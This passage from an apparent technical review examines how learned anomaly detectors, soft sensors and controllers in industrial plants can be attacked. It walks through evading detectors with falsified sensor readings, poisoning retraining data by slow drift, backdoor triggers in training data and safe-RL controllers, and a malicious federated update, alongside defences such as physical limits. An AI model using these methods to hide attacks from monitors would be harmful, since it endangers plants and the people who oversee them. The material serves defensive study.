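The US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory developed the best-known method of this kind, Cyber-Informed Engineering. Wright and Lampe (2024), in *Cyber-Informed Engineering Notes Workbook*, treat every digital device as a general-purpose computer with some special logic on top, which an attacker can subvert. Chanoski (2024), in *Cyber-Enabled Sabotage, Critical Function Assurance, and Cyber-Informed Engineering*, lists as one of the laboratory's working assumptions that existing security efforts are not enough to protect control systems. Cyber-Informed Engineering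 was not designed for machine learning and does not depend on any claim about it.

Wright and Sachs (2023) explain the procedure in *Engineering-In Cybersecurity*. The design team first identifies the functions whose failure would be catastrophic. It then looks for places where digital technology could cause that failure. One of the examples is "invalid data which would drive an automated action". The false level reading is such a case, whether the data deceived a neural network or a simple PLC program. Finally, the team changes the design so that the event cannot happen or does less harm.

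To compare possible changes, Wright and Sachs borrow a ranking from workplace safety, with the most effective kind first. Applied to the tank, it might give:

1. Elimination: remove the write-back path, so that no AI system can send the PLC a setpoint.
2. Substitution: let the AI system choose only among three setpoints that an engineer has approved.
3. Engineered control: fit an overflow pipe at 2.2 metres that leads to a catch tank.
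4. Administrative control: have an operator measure the level by hand every hour.
5. Protective equipment: build a wall around the tank to contain a spill.

The overflow pipe works rather well against the attack by false readings. The true level rises by a tenth of a millimetre a second, so it reaches the pipe after about 33 minutes and stops there. The intruder's device keeps lowering the reading as if the tank were still filling, so the reported level starts to fall. The PLC then speeds up the pump, and the detector receives a growing mismatch that was probably absent from its training data. An intruder who knew about the pipe could stop lowering the reading in time and stay hidden, but the tank would still not overfill. The hourly measurement is cheaper but weaker, because without the pipe the level could be 36 centimetres too high before anyone noticed.

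Wright and Sachs add the condition that an engineered control must not depend on a digital mechanism. Idaho National Laboratory does not apply this condition everywhere. Its report on a database of such controls describes them as acting at "the physical and algorithmic levels", which could include limits written in software. A limit inside the PLC program would stop a bad setpoint from an AI system, but not an intruder who can edit the program.

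The full method has twelve principles, and Wright and Lampe attach a key question to each. The table applies them to the tank.

| Principle | Question for the tank's engineers |
|---|---|
| Consequence-focused design | Which outcomes are unacceptable, such as a spill or a spoiled batch? |
| Engineered controls | What would prevent those outcomes or reduce the damage? |
| Secure information architecture | How can staff verify the level without trusting the sensor? |
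| Design simplification | Which features could the plant do without, such as remote programming of the PLC? |
| Layered defences | If one protection fails, do the others still work? |
| Active defence | What are the early signs of trouble, and who acts on them? |
| Interdependency evaluation | What does the tank need from other systems, and what do they need from it? |
| Digital asset awareness | Where are the computers, and what could each be made to do? |
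| Cyber-secure supply chain controls | Does the firm that supplied the detector deliver the security the plant needs? |
| Planned resilience | How does the plant keep running even if the PLC or the detector fails? |
| Engineering information control | Who can see the drawings and the height at which the safety system trips? |
| Organisational culture | Do people's everyday decisions fit the security goals? |

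Only some of these concern pipes and switches. Supporters of the other two views also care about the supply chain and the early signs of trouble. The method differs from theirs because everything else in it follows from the list of unacceptable outcomes. *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety* extends the idea to plants with AI and treats the whole path from a digital disturbance to a physical consequence, not just the model, as the object of analysis.

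A physical limit protects only against harm that someone foresaw. If the intruder raises the level reading instead of lowering it, the PLC pumps too little, the tank runs low, and the overflow pipe does not protect the equipment downstream. A wrong estimate from the soft sensor can ruin the product while every level and pressure stays normal. Extraction causes no physical event that a limit could contain. The approach may also require expensive changes in an old plant, since Wright and Sachs themselves say that engineers have the widest choice of remedies early in design. In a report on hazards analysis, Idaho National Laboratory calls the approach cost-effective because it reuses existing safety processes, and that seems fair for the analysis itself.

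### Where the views agree, and where they divide

The three views overlap a great deal. The *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* states that its method complements existing cybersecurity standards rather than replacing them. Kim and colleagues include physical rules for incoming data among a model's defences, and Lee and Conway want every plant to rehearse one worst case. Official advice from CISA and ASD's ACSC draws on all three views, telling owners to keep their traditional controls, use ATLAS alongside ATT&CK when they model threats, and be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation.

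The views differ most on where to start. Lee and Conway start with real incidents because those are likely to happen again, and they warn that scenarios built from consequences are "the art of the possible" and can become overwhelming. Wright and Lampe tell the team to list the worst outcomes before asking how likely a cyberattack is to cause them. Both methods lead to much the same spending on attacks with a long record, such as a stolen VPN login. But attacks on models have almost no record in industry, so the choice of method may decide whether a plant spends anything on defending against them.

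Lee and Conway also disagree with Kim and colleagues about alarms. Lee and Conway advise security staff to concentrate on alerts that match their chosen scenarios, because looking for every anomaly takes more work than a team can sustain. Kim and colleagues value learned detectors because they can flag anomalies that match no known attack. A plant that followed Lee and Conway closely would rely less on such detectors, and so would lose less if an attacker deceived one.

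The disagreements come down to seven questions that evidence can address. Not every author has written about every question, so some of the predictions below are inferences from the reasoning behind each view.

| Question | If established controls are enough | If the model needs its own protection | If the plant must bound the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can false sensor values pass a learned model? | Sometimes, but getting into position to send them usually leaves traces | Often, and hardened models resist much better | Yes, even with hardened models, so the damage depends on physical limits |
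| Can training data and supplied models carry an attack? | Rarely in practice, and supplier checks and access control deal with most cases | Yes, and acceptance tests and hashes miss it | Yes, but the same limits hold wherever the fault came from |
| What must an attacker reach and know? | A great deal, most of it behind ordinary controls | Less than it seems, because a copied model can replace inside access | It matters less, because good limits hold even against an insider |
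| What changes when language models and agents connect to plant systems? | Little, if the plant restricts and logs them like any other remote user | A lot, because harmful instructions can arrive in legitimate text | The risk depends mainly on which commands they can send |
| Does AI remove the need for rare skill and time? | It speeds up known techniques, which makes known defences more urgent | It also makes attacks on models easier to design | Plants should already assume a skilled attacker |
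| Should plants harden the model or limit what it can do? | Access control and monitoring prevent more harm than either | Hardening brings large gains that tests can measure | Attackers adapt to hardening, while independent limits still hold |
| Do existing standards and laws cover the model? | Mostly, because they already cover software and networks | No, they leave gaps around training data and model behaviour | They do enough if they require limits that work without the model |

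## Whether false sensor values can pass a learned model

False sensor values can pass a learned model on test systems. Since 2019, several research teams have altered the readings from a plant under attack and got them past detectors that had flagged the originals. One team did this live on a water-distribution rig. Some of these detectors missed more than 30 per cent of the attack data before anyone tried to deceive them, so the results need to be interpreted with care.

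### A detector that rebuilds its input

Many of the detectors in this research are autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses the plant's readings into an internal code and then rebuilds the readings from that code. Like the learned detector on the example tank, it trains only on normal data, so the rebuilt readings come out wrong when the usual relations between sensors break. The detector adds up the squared differences between the actual readings x and the rebuilt readings x̂, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold θ:

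‖x − x̂‖² > θ

Suppose the example plant adds a second tank of the same size and joins the two near the bottom with a pipe, so that their levels normally match. The plant scales each level so that 0 means empty and 1 means the full three metres. The simplest autoencoder for these two readings, x1 and x2, stores only their average and rebuilds both readings as that average. The error is then

(x1 − x2)² / 2

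With a threshold of 0.02, the detector tolerates a gap of up to 0.2 between the readings, or 60 centimetres of liquid.

An intruder now closes the valve in the connecting pipe and fills the first tank to 2.7 metres while the second stands at 1.5. The true readings of 0.9 and 0.5 give an error of 0.08, so the detector raises an alarm. If the intruder can falsify the first reading and reports 0.65, the error falls to 0.01125 and there is no alarm. The operator then sees levels of 1.95 and 1.5 metres, which look slightly uneven but not dangerous.

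If the intruder can falsify only the second reading, a value of 0.75 also keeps the detector from raising an alarm, since the error is again 0.01125. But the first sensor still reports its true value of 0.9, which trips a plain high-level alarm set at 0.8. This alarm involves no machine learning and could be a single line in the PLC's program. For an intruder with the same knowledge of the detector, success therefore depends on which sensor wire they reached.

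### What the attacker has to solve

Researchers treat evasion as an optimisation problem. The attacker starts with true readings x that would trigger an alarm and looks for changes δ that bring the error down:

minimise error(x + δ) until it is no greater than θ

The difficulty lies in the constraints:

- δ must be zero for every sensor the attacker cannot alter.
- The altered readings must satisfy every physical relation and fixed rule that the plant checks.
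- The attacker must find δ before the next reading is due.

In the two-tank example, an intruder who controls the first reading can report anything from 0.3 to 0.7. An intruder who controls only the second has no solution, because no value of x2 can switch off the high-level alarm on x1.

Physical relations also limit how readings can change over time. If the reported level of the first tank dropped from 0.9 to 0.65 within a second, 1,500 litres would seem to have vanished. A detector that compares successive readings would probably catch that, so the intruder has to start falsifying the readings as soon as the two levels begin to diverge.

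### Hiding attacks on a water network

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) tested how far these constraints protect a plant by attacking an existing open-source autoencoder. The autoencoder averages the squared errors instead of summing them, which only changes the scale of the threshold. Its designers set the threshold so that 99.5 per cent of the errors on normal training data fell below it.

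The team used two test systems. BATADAL is a simulated water network with 43 sensors that report every 15 minutes, and its data include 14 attacks. WADI is a physical water-distribution rig at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The team used 82 of its sensors, which report every second, and data from 15 attacks.

They compared three ways of hiding an attack. In a replay, the attacker records normal readings and later sends them in place of the true ones. In a search, an attacker who knows the detector completely finds the reading that contributes most to the error, tries other values from that sensor's normal range, and repeats this until the error is low enough. In the third method, an attacker who doesn't know the detector's internals trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal data and passes the true readings through it. Because the autoencoder has learned to produce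 normal readings, its output looks normal even when the true readings do not.

The table gives the detector's recall, which is the share of readings taken during an attack that it flagged.

| Test system and sensors the attacker could alter | No concealment | Replay | Search | Attacker's autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all sensors | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL, sensors of one PLC | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
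| WADI, all sensors | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI, sensors of one PLC | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

An attacker who controls every sensor can simply replay old recordings, which conceal an attack at least as well as the search does. Replay becomes unreliable when the attacker controls fewer sensors, because the recorded values conflict with the current values from the other sensors. When Erba and colleagues varied the number of sensors the attacker controlled on BATADAL, replay caused more alarms than no concealment until that number reached about 40 of the 43. The other two methods avoid such conflicts. On WADI, altering 4 of the 82 sensors cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12.

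These figures describe individual readings, and an operator may need only one alarm to start investigating. During a one-hour attack on WADI, a recall of 0.12 would still produce about seven minutes of alarms. But the detector also flagged about 1 per cent of normal readings, or about 14 minutes of false alarms a day, and an operator used to those might well ignore the seven minutes of real ones.

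The live test on WADI used 62 sensors, read every ten seconds. The team manipulated the rig's actuators in five ways, for 1 to 22 minutes each. The detector caught four of the five manipulations when they were not concealed, but none when the team concealed them with either the search or the attacker's autoencoder. The team simulated falsifying the readings and assumed that the attacker could alter all of them. The test therefore shows that the calculations are fast enough for a running plant, but not that an intruder could take over 62 sensors.

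The attacker in this study already has access to the traffic between the PLCs and the supervisory system, which established controls are meant to prevent. Erba and colleagues accept that full authentication of sensor signals would eventually stop the attack at the process level, though with drawbacks for normal operation. They add that an intruder could instead alter the data on the historian or on the computer that runs the detector.

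### Why one disguise does not fit every moment

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that adding one very faint pattern to natural images makes a classifier mislabel most of them. The same pattern also worked well against other networks. If this carried over to industry, an attacker could calculate one set of offsets in advance and leave behind a cheap device that adds them to the sensor readings.

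It carries over less well to industrial fault detection, according to the study by Zhuo and colleagues in Kim's survey. One reason may be that the right false value depends on what the rest of the plant is doing. In the two-tank example, subtracting 0.25 from the first reading hides the overfilled tank. But if the device keeps subtracting 0.25 when both tanks stand at 0.6, the detector receives 0.35 and 0.6, the error is 0.03125, and the device itself causes an alarm.

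Erba and colleagues also consider universal disturbances suited to static systems and calculate new values at every step. This makes the attack harder to prepare, but each calculation is quick. On WADI, the attacker's autoencoder needed about 5 milliseconds for each set of readings. The search took 0.6 seconds on average and probably missed the one-second deadline occasionally. On BATADAL, where readings come every 15 minutes, the search took just over two seconds.

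### Getting past fixed rules as well

The high-level alarm in the two-tank example is a simple rule checker, and real plants usually check many rules. In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to deceive a learned detector and a rule checker at the same time, using recorded data from WADI and from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant built for security research. One of SWaT's 23 rules requires the inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the level in the first tank falls to 500 millimetres or less.

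Their detector predicts the next readings from the recent past and keeps a running total of how far the actual readings depart from the prediction. For each reading it calculates

S[i] = max(0, S[i−1] + d[i] − c)

where d is the latest gap between prediction and reading, and c is a small allowance for ordinary noise. A matching total covers gaps in the other direction. If a level reading is off by 3 millimetres every second and the allowance is 1 millimetre, the total grows by 2 millimetres a second and passes a limit of 50 after 26 seconds. A gap smaller than the allowance never adds up to anything, so an attacker who keeps each gap that small can continue indefinitely.

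The attack uses the detector's gradient, which shows for each input whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. To hide an attack, Jia and colleagues move every input a fixed distance in the direction that lowers the error:

x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient)

Moving the inputs in the opposite direction causes false alarms during normal operation. The team changed sensor readings by 1 or 10 per cent. Pumps and valves have only a few possible states, so the attack instead reports a different state for them, such as "off" for a running pump.

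The rule checker easily caught many of these falsified records, because its decisions depend mainly on the states of pumps and valves. The team therefore added a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. It starts with many combinations of reported pump and valve states and mainly selects those that pass the rules with the least change. It then recombines and randomly alters them, and repeats the process. The attacker needs to know only whether a given record passes, not what the rules are.

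With this addition, the falsified data got past the rule checkers, and the detectors' accuracy fell by around half on average. This result is weaker than it sounds, because accuracy counts false alarms as well as missed attacks, and the attack produced both. In one SWaT test with noise on sensors and actuators, the detector still flagged 84 per cent of the attack data, and much of the loss in accuracy came from false alarms. Causing false alarms is itself a serious attack, since operators may switch the detector off, but it doesn't hide anything from the detector.

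Using recordings also limits the study. The attacker alters data on their way to the PLC, and a real PLC would respond to the false values by moving pumps and valves, which would change the next readings. A recording can't show that response. The team relabeled the altered data to check whether a physical attack was still under way, but they took the new labels from the recorded values.

The result still counts against relying on rules of this kind. SWaT's rules mostly link a level to the state of a pump or valve, and small errors in the sensor readings rarely affect them. The tank equation, which links the numerical readings, would restrict the attacker more.

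### Estimates, maintenance forecasts and the operator's screen

A detector gives the attacker a threshold to stay below. A soft sensor has no threshold, and any change to its inputs changes its estimate. Suppose the soft sensor on the example tank has learned that

thickness = 20 × pump current − 25 × flow

in some suitable unit. At 5 amperes and 2 litres a second, the estimate is 50, which is what the plant wants. The liquid then thickens until the pump draws 5.5 amperes at the same flow, and the estimate should rise to 60. An intruder who reports the current as 5 amperes keeps it at 50. If a control loop uses the estimate to decide how much thinner to add, it adds none.

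The operator is unlikely to notice the problem. The screen shows a current of 5 amperes, a flow of 2 litres a second and a thickness of 50. These values are consistent with one another, so anyone who checks the estimate against its inputs will find it correct. In this plant, only the twice-daily laboratory test would reveal the problem, after up to 12 hours of bad product.

If a neural network replaced this simple formula, the attacker would have to find the false values by search or with a gradient, but the aim would be the same. If a learned detector also monitors the pump, the false readings must make the soft sensor give the estimate the operator expects while keeping the detector's error below its threshold. Each additional model that uses the same inputs adds another condition, but all the models still depend on the same falsified current reading.

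Deceiving a model is a different task from deceiving a person. Erba and colleagues counted alarms and did not test operators' reactions. In the study by Jia and colleagues, the larger disturbance changes sensor readings by 10 per cent, which on the example tank would mean 20 or 30 centimetres. If the change switched direction from one second to the next, the level on the operator's screen would jump up and down. A technician standing beside a running pump might also not believe a false report that it is off.

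Predictive maintenance models face similar attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2021) applies gradient methods to a neural network that diagnoses machine faults, to turn a "normal" diagnosis into a "faulty" one or the reverse. Hiding a worn pump bearing could lead to a breakdown, and faking wear would cause a needless shutdown. The attack assumes full access to the model and its training data, which the paper describes as impractical in most settings. It also tailors each disturbance to a single input.

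An attacker who targets maintenance forecasts has plenty of time to calculate false sensor values, because wear develops over weeks. But the attacker also has to keep falsifying the readings for that long, and a technician with a handheld meter could discover during any routine inspection that they differ from the real values.

### Detectors trained on past attacks

The detectors in the studies by Erba and Jia learn only what normal operation looks like. A supervised detector trains on labelled examples of both normal operation and attacks. Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020) tested supervised detectors on data from a scaled-down power system in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*. The data contained 55,663 malicious and 22,714 harmless records, each with 128 values. Most were electrical measurements, and the rest came from logs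 and security alerts.

Their two best detectors were a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and J48, which builds a single tree. The team altered the test data by finding and changing the values that most affect a model's output. They knew the training data but not the model they were attacking. The random forest's performance fell by 16 percentage points and J48's by 20.

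Decision trees are the kind of readable model that Berghoff and colleagues suggested for data in tables, so this result shows that readability alone does not make a model hard to deceive. However, the J48 tree was unpruned and could split on any of 128 values, so it may have been too large to read in practice.

In *A False Sense of Security*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) found that supervised detectors have a more basic problem, even without an adversary. Researchers often report detection rates above 99 per cent for such detectors, usually after splitting a dataset at random, so that the same types of attack appear in both the training and test data. Kus and colleagues trained three published detectors, leaving out one type or category of attack at a time, and then tested whether each detector recognised the omitted attacks.

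The data came from a small gas pipeline with one pressure sensor, a pump and a valve, and covered 35 types of attack in seven categories. A random forest trained on every category caught 97.8 per cent of the messages that maliciously changed the controller's parameters, but only 2.2 per cent when the team left that category out of training. In the same kind of test, the share of malicious commands to change the equipment's state that a neural network caught fell from 90.3 to 6.3 per cent. Two of the three detectors still caught nearly all messages with malicious function codes, the part of a message that tells a device what kind of operation to perform.

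Three of the attack types use false, random pressure readings. Two use absurd values, such as zero or a 32-digit number, and the detectors recognised these even without having trained on them. The third mostly uses pressures within the normal range, such as 7.52, and detection fell sharply in all three detectors when the team left it out of training. Nobody had optimised these values, so being plausible and unfamiliar was enough to make them harder to detect.

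An attacker facing a supervised detector may therefore not need the mathematics in the other studies. Those studies also prove less if the detector would have missed a new attack anyway, because the evasion then achieves less.

Kus and colleagues used only one dataset and three detectors. They tried to rebuild several others from published descriptions but could not reproduce the reported results, so it is unclear how well those detectors work. Their experiment also doesn't apply to detectors that train only on normal data, since these have no list of known attacks. But such detectors generally miss more attacks and raise more false alarms, which is consistent with the recall of 0.60 and 0.68 that Erba and colleagues measured before any concealment.

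### True values that arrive late

In the most recent experiment, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (*Baiting AI*, 2026) delayed the messages that carry sensor readings but left the readings unchanged. They attacked a rig in which a Siemens PLC controls the mixing of liquids from two reservoirs in a third tank. A delayed reading can be wrong by the time it arrives. If the level in the example tank is rising by one millimetre a second, a reading that arrives ten seconds late is a centimetre too low.

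The team trained two programs by reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error according to a numerical reward. One program chooses when to interfere and for how long, and the other chooses which messages to delay. The reward rises with the disturbance to the process and falls with the chance of detection. The team trained the programs in a simulation and then tested them on the physical rig.

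Five neural-network detectors were used to detect the attack. The table shows the range of their recall against random delays and against the stealthier of the two strategies the programs learned.

| Attack | Recall of the five detectors |
|---|---|
| Random delays | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Learned delays, attacker knows nothing about the detector | 0.69 to 0.70 |
| Learned delays, attacker has partial knowledge | 0.28 to 0.37 |
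| Learned delays, attacker has full knowledge | 0.001 or less |

The attackers without any knowledge did more damage than the recall suggests. Only about half of the detectors' alarms were correct against them, compared with at least 82 per cent against random delays. Some of this drop may have the cause that Kus and colleagues identified, since the learned delays form a pattern that may have been absent from the detectors' training data.

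A few of the published figures cannot be right. One entry lists a precision of 0.51, a recall of 0.70 and an F1 score of 0.0099. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it should be about 0.59. The broad differences between the rows of the table are large enough to remain despite such errors, but the third decimal place means little.

Pasikhani and colleagues also measured effects on the process, which many evasion studies leave out. The stealthier strategy made the rig miss its setpoints by 3 per cent across 100 runs, and the more aggressive one by 9 per cent. In the test the team used to tune the attack, the stealthier strategy reduced throughput by 4.1 per cent and made the actuators move 7.9 per cent more often, which would wear them out sooner. On the example tank, a 3 per cent error is six centimetres, which is too little to reach the overflow pipe or trip the safety system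 but could spoil a product that needs exact proportions. The extra wear would look like ordinary ageing.

The experiment did not test whether detectors based on fixed physical rules would have caught the delays. Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to work best on batch processes such as blending and dosing, where buffers and normal variation hide small delays. They write that in fast motion control and safety loops, a delay of even a few milliseconds may break a fixed rule or stand out.

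## Whether training data and supplied models can carry an attack

An intruder who relies on evasion has to keep falsifying readings for as long as the physical attack lasts. If the intruder can change what the model learns, the model will miss the attack without this continued falsification. Researchers have done this to attack detectors for water plants, both by falsifying the readings used for retraining and by tampering with the training set before the detector was installed. But their results depend heavily on the detector's settings, and one of the earliest studies concluded that such detectors resist poisoning well.

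### How retraining lets an intruder in

Plant operators retrain models because the process changes. A worn pump draws more current, cold weather thickens the liquid, and a new product may need a different flow. A detector trained only on last year's data will raise false alarms about all of these. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites a comparison of two datasets recorded at different times on the same test plant. The process had drifted so far that a detector trained on the older data was useless, and retraining on newer data solved the problem.

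Retraining uses ordinary operating data as training data. Anyone who can falsify a sensor reading can therefore influence the model without access to the computer that trains it.

Suppose the example plant puts a temperature sensor on the pump's bearing, with a very simple learned detector. The detector stores a mean, which starts at 50 degrees, and accepts any reading within 5 degrees of it. After each accepted reading it updates the mean:

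new mean = 0.9 × old mean + 0.1 × new reading

A reading of 70 would mean that the bearing is overheating, and it would raise an alarm. But suppose an intruder puts a device on the sensor wire that always reports a temperature 4.9 degrees above the current mean. The detector accepts each reading, which raises the mean by 0.1 × 4.9 = 0.49 degrees. After 31 updates the mean is 65.19, so the detector accepts anything up to 70.19. The intruder can then remove the device and let the bearing overheat, and the detector will treat the true reading of 70 as normal.

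However, the detector now classifies 50 degrees as abnormal, so it will raise an alarm if the device comes off before the bearing heats up. A neural network is more useful to an attacker because it can learn to classify a second pattern as normal while still accepting the first.

A tighter tolerance slows this attack. If the detector accepts only readings within 2.5 degrees of the mean, and the intruder's readings stay 2.4 degrees above it, the attack takes 73 updates instead of 31. A fixed limit on how far the mean can move stops the attack. If any move of more than 5 degrees from the starting value needs an engineer's approval, the intruder gets stuck after ten updates, with the mean at 54.9. The drawback is that an engineer also has to approve real changes of that size, such as those caused by a very hot summer.

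### Poisoning a detector for a water plant

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tests poisoning on an autoencoder, a detector that rebuilds its input, with data from the SWaT water-treatment plant. The attacker controls only a sensor outside the protected network, so the PLC and the detector receive the same false value. In the evasion study by Erba and colleagues, the attacker could send each a different value. The attacker here also knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains. Only readings that raise no alarm enter the training data, so the poisoned readings must also pass the detector.

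The attacker's task is to choose poison P that solves this problem:

minimise error(attack) after training on the old data and P

while error(P) ≤ θ and error(normal data) ≤ θ

where θ is the alarm threshold. The last condition keeps the retrained detector from raising false alarms, which might make someone look into it.

The team used two methods to find the poison. Interpolation starts from normal readings and tries a point halfway to the planned attack. If that raises an alarm, it tries a smaller step. If not, the detector trains on the new readings and the search continues from there. Back-gradient optimisation runs the training process backwards to calculate how a small change in the poison would alter the trained model.

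Neither method could make the detector accept any of ten SWaT attacks at their original size. When the team shrank the attacks, the detector accepted four. One of the four needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold, and lowering the threshold stopped it. Giving the detector two more related signals stopped the other three. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that detectors of this kind "cannot easily be manipulated".

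Later that year, Kravchik and colleagues got a very different result with seven of the same attacks. They tested each attack on detectors that examine 2, 10, 20 or 30 consecutive readings at a time, which gives 28 combinations. Interpolation succeeded in 25 of them and the back-gradient method in 20. The table shows how many poisoning samples interpolation needed. Each sample is a stretch of falsified readings that follows the plant's normal cycle.

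| False water level the attacker wants accepted | Threshold | 2 readings | 10 readings | 20 readings | 30 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 tank, rising 1 mm a second | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Stage 1 tank, above the high limit | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| Stage 1 tank, below the danger limit | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |
| Stage 3 tank, above the danger limit (first attack) | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
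| Stage 3 tank, above the danger limit (second attack) | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Stage 3 tank, falling 1 mm a second | 0.1 | 3 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Stage 4 tank, below the low limit | 0.1 | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |

The results probably reversed mainly because of how the later study reconstructed the attacks. The SWaT recordings contain the false readings but not the true ones, so the later study applied similar changes to normal data. Its largest changes equalled the sensor's full normal range. In the earlier study, one false level was 1.8 on a scale where normal readings ran from 0 to 1. The later results therefore show that an attacker can poison a detector into accepting a large change, but not necessarily one that takes readings far outside anything the plant has recorded.

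The later study also weakens one of the earlier recommendations: monitoring extra signals is not a dependable defence on its own. Two of the attacks on the stage 1 tank succeeded even though monitoring the same four signals had stopped poisoning before.

### What made poisoning fail or cost more

Lowering the detector's threshold helped most. At 0.1, attacks needed more samples and many failed. The team found that the threshold could be as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms on the SWaT data, so their default of 0.2 was four times as high as necessary. The results at 0.2 may therefore overstate the danger to a well-tuned detector.

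Examining longer stretches of readings also made poisoning harder, as the table shows, and lowered the detector's average F1 score only slightly, from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. When two detectors ran side by side, one with short stretches and one with long, one attack on artificial data needed 62 samples instead of 8 or 5. That delays an attacker considerably, but it did not prevent the poisoning.

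In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) added two attacks from BATADAL and one from WADI, and poisoned most versions of the detector on both datasets. They also tested poisoning without assuming that the attacker knows the detector. On artificial data, they used poison prepared for an autoencoder against a convolutional network, and it failed in all 70 tests. The convolutional network's error on the attack fell by about as much as the autoencoder's, but not enough to avoid an alarm.

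Most of these experiments used fixed data, in which the plant can't react to the poison. The 2022 study therefore moved to the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant with 20 controllers. The controllers corrected small and medium false readings, and large ones triggered an immediate safety shutdown. After a long search, the team found four attacks that worked. In one, the attacker adds 7 units to the reported flow out of a separator for almost three hours. The controller closes a valve to compensate, so liquid builds up there. When the false readings stop, the valve opens, the liquid floods the next vessel, and the plant shuts down.

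Poisoning the detector before such an attack was harder still, because every poisoned reading also moved the valves. The timing of an attack could determine whether it caused a shutdown, and for one of the four attacks, earlier poisoning made shutdowns more likely. The attacker needed two extra models, one to predict how the plant would respond to the poison and one to predict whether it would shut down. An intruder at a real plant would have to build both from data about that plant, and a mistake could shut it down before the planned attack. An early shutdown would still cost the owner money, but it would also lead engineers to look for a cause.

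### A backdoor made of pumps and valves

Poisoning of this kind prepares a detector to miss one planned attack. A backdoor is more flexible, since the attacker can decide later what to hide. In *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) built a backdoor for BATADAL, the simulated water network. Their attacker is either an insider who can change the training data or the outside company that trains the detector.

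The trigger is a combination of pump and valve states that never occurs in normal operation. BATADAL has 12 pumps and valves, each reported as 0 or 1, which makes 2^12 = 4,096 combinations. Only 88 of them appear in the training data, so the attacker can choose from the other 4,008. The attacker writes one of these into 2 to 20 per cent of the training rows and leaves the normal sensor values unchanged. The detector learns to treat this combination as normal. During a physical attack, the attacker reports the same combination to the detector, which then tends to accept even abnormal sensor values.

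With the best triggers, the detector's average recall over 14 attacks fell from 0.58 to 0.19, and for two of the attacks it fell to zero. These are the best results the team observed, and they varied with the random choice of training rows. In ten repetitions on a separate test set, recall ranged from 0.44 to 0.55, compared with 0.999 for the clean detector. An attacker who could change only the devices connected to one PLC reduced average recall over the 14 attacks only to 0.52.

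An acceptance test might not have revealed the backdoor. On the original test data, without the trigger, the detector's accuracy fell only from 0.936 to 0.919. Recall fell substantially, from 0.60 to 0.47, but this had little effect on accuracy because most of the test data are normal. Even a buyer who measured recall would need a clean version of the detector to know that 0.60 was possible.

A simple rule that raises an alarm at any combination outside the 88 known ones would catch the trigger every time, unless the attacker could also deceive the rule checker. The rule would raise a false alarm whenever operators used a new combination for a good reason, but that may be rare on a settled plant. A trigger made of ordinary sensor values would avoid such a rule, but when Walita and colleagues tried one, it hid attacks less well.

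Walita and colleagues also tested the earlier poisoning method on attacks it had not been designed to hide. They could not get comparable results on BATADAL, so they used the original team's SWaT models and data. They tested each of seven poisoned detectors on the six attacks that its poisoning had not targeted, and the detectors raised no alarm in 26 of the 42 cases. They present this as evidence that poisoning does not carry over reliably. The result also suggests that defenders could check for poisoning by testing a detector on attacks the plant has on file, because a detector poisoned to miss one attack may start missing others. However, poisoning may not have caused all 26 misses, since two of the attacks change the level so gradually that the detector barely reacts to them.

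### Backdoors in models that control equipment

A backdoored detector can only fail to warn. A backdoor in a model that operates equipment can cause the harm directly. Some experimental controllers use safe reinforcement learning, in which the software learns by trial and error to earn a high reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit:

maximise average reward, while average cost ≤ limit

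For the example tank, the reward could be the amount of product delivered, and the cost could be the number of seconds the level is above 2.2 metres. A backdoored controller could stay within the limit in every ordinary test and overfill the tank only when a certain pair of valves is closed. Because the tests don't include this trigger, the measured average cost stays low. *PNAct* (2025) is about creating backdoors in safe reinforcement learning, and it cites 2024 work by Jiang, Liu and Kong on the same danger in cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical equipment.

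The word "safe" in the method's name therefore means less than a plant engineer might expect. It describes the controller's average behaviour under its training conditions. The safety system on the example tank still cuts the power at 2.8 metres because it does not depend on anything the controller has learned.

Models that only inform human decisions can be dangerous too. Grid operators could use a model to predict whether the network will remain stable after a fault. If a backdoor made it predict stability whenever a certain pattern of voltages appeared, the operators might not relieve an overloaded line.

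### When several plants train one model

A single plant may have recorded too few faults to train a good model, and its owner may not want to share production data with competitors. Federated learning lets several sites train a shared model without exchanging their data. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. The server combines the changes, usually by averaging them, and sends the updated model back to every site.

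Suppose ten companies share the bearing detector. At nine honest sites, the data gives no reason to change the mean of 50 degrees, so each site sends a change of 0. The tenth site is malicious and sends +150. The average change is 15, so the shared mean rises to 65 in a single round, whereas the slow drift on one sensor wire took 31 updates to reach 65.

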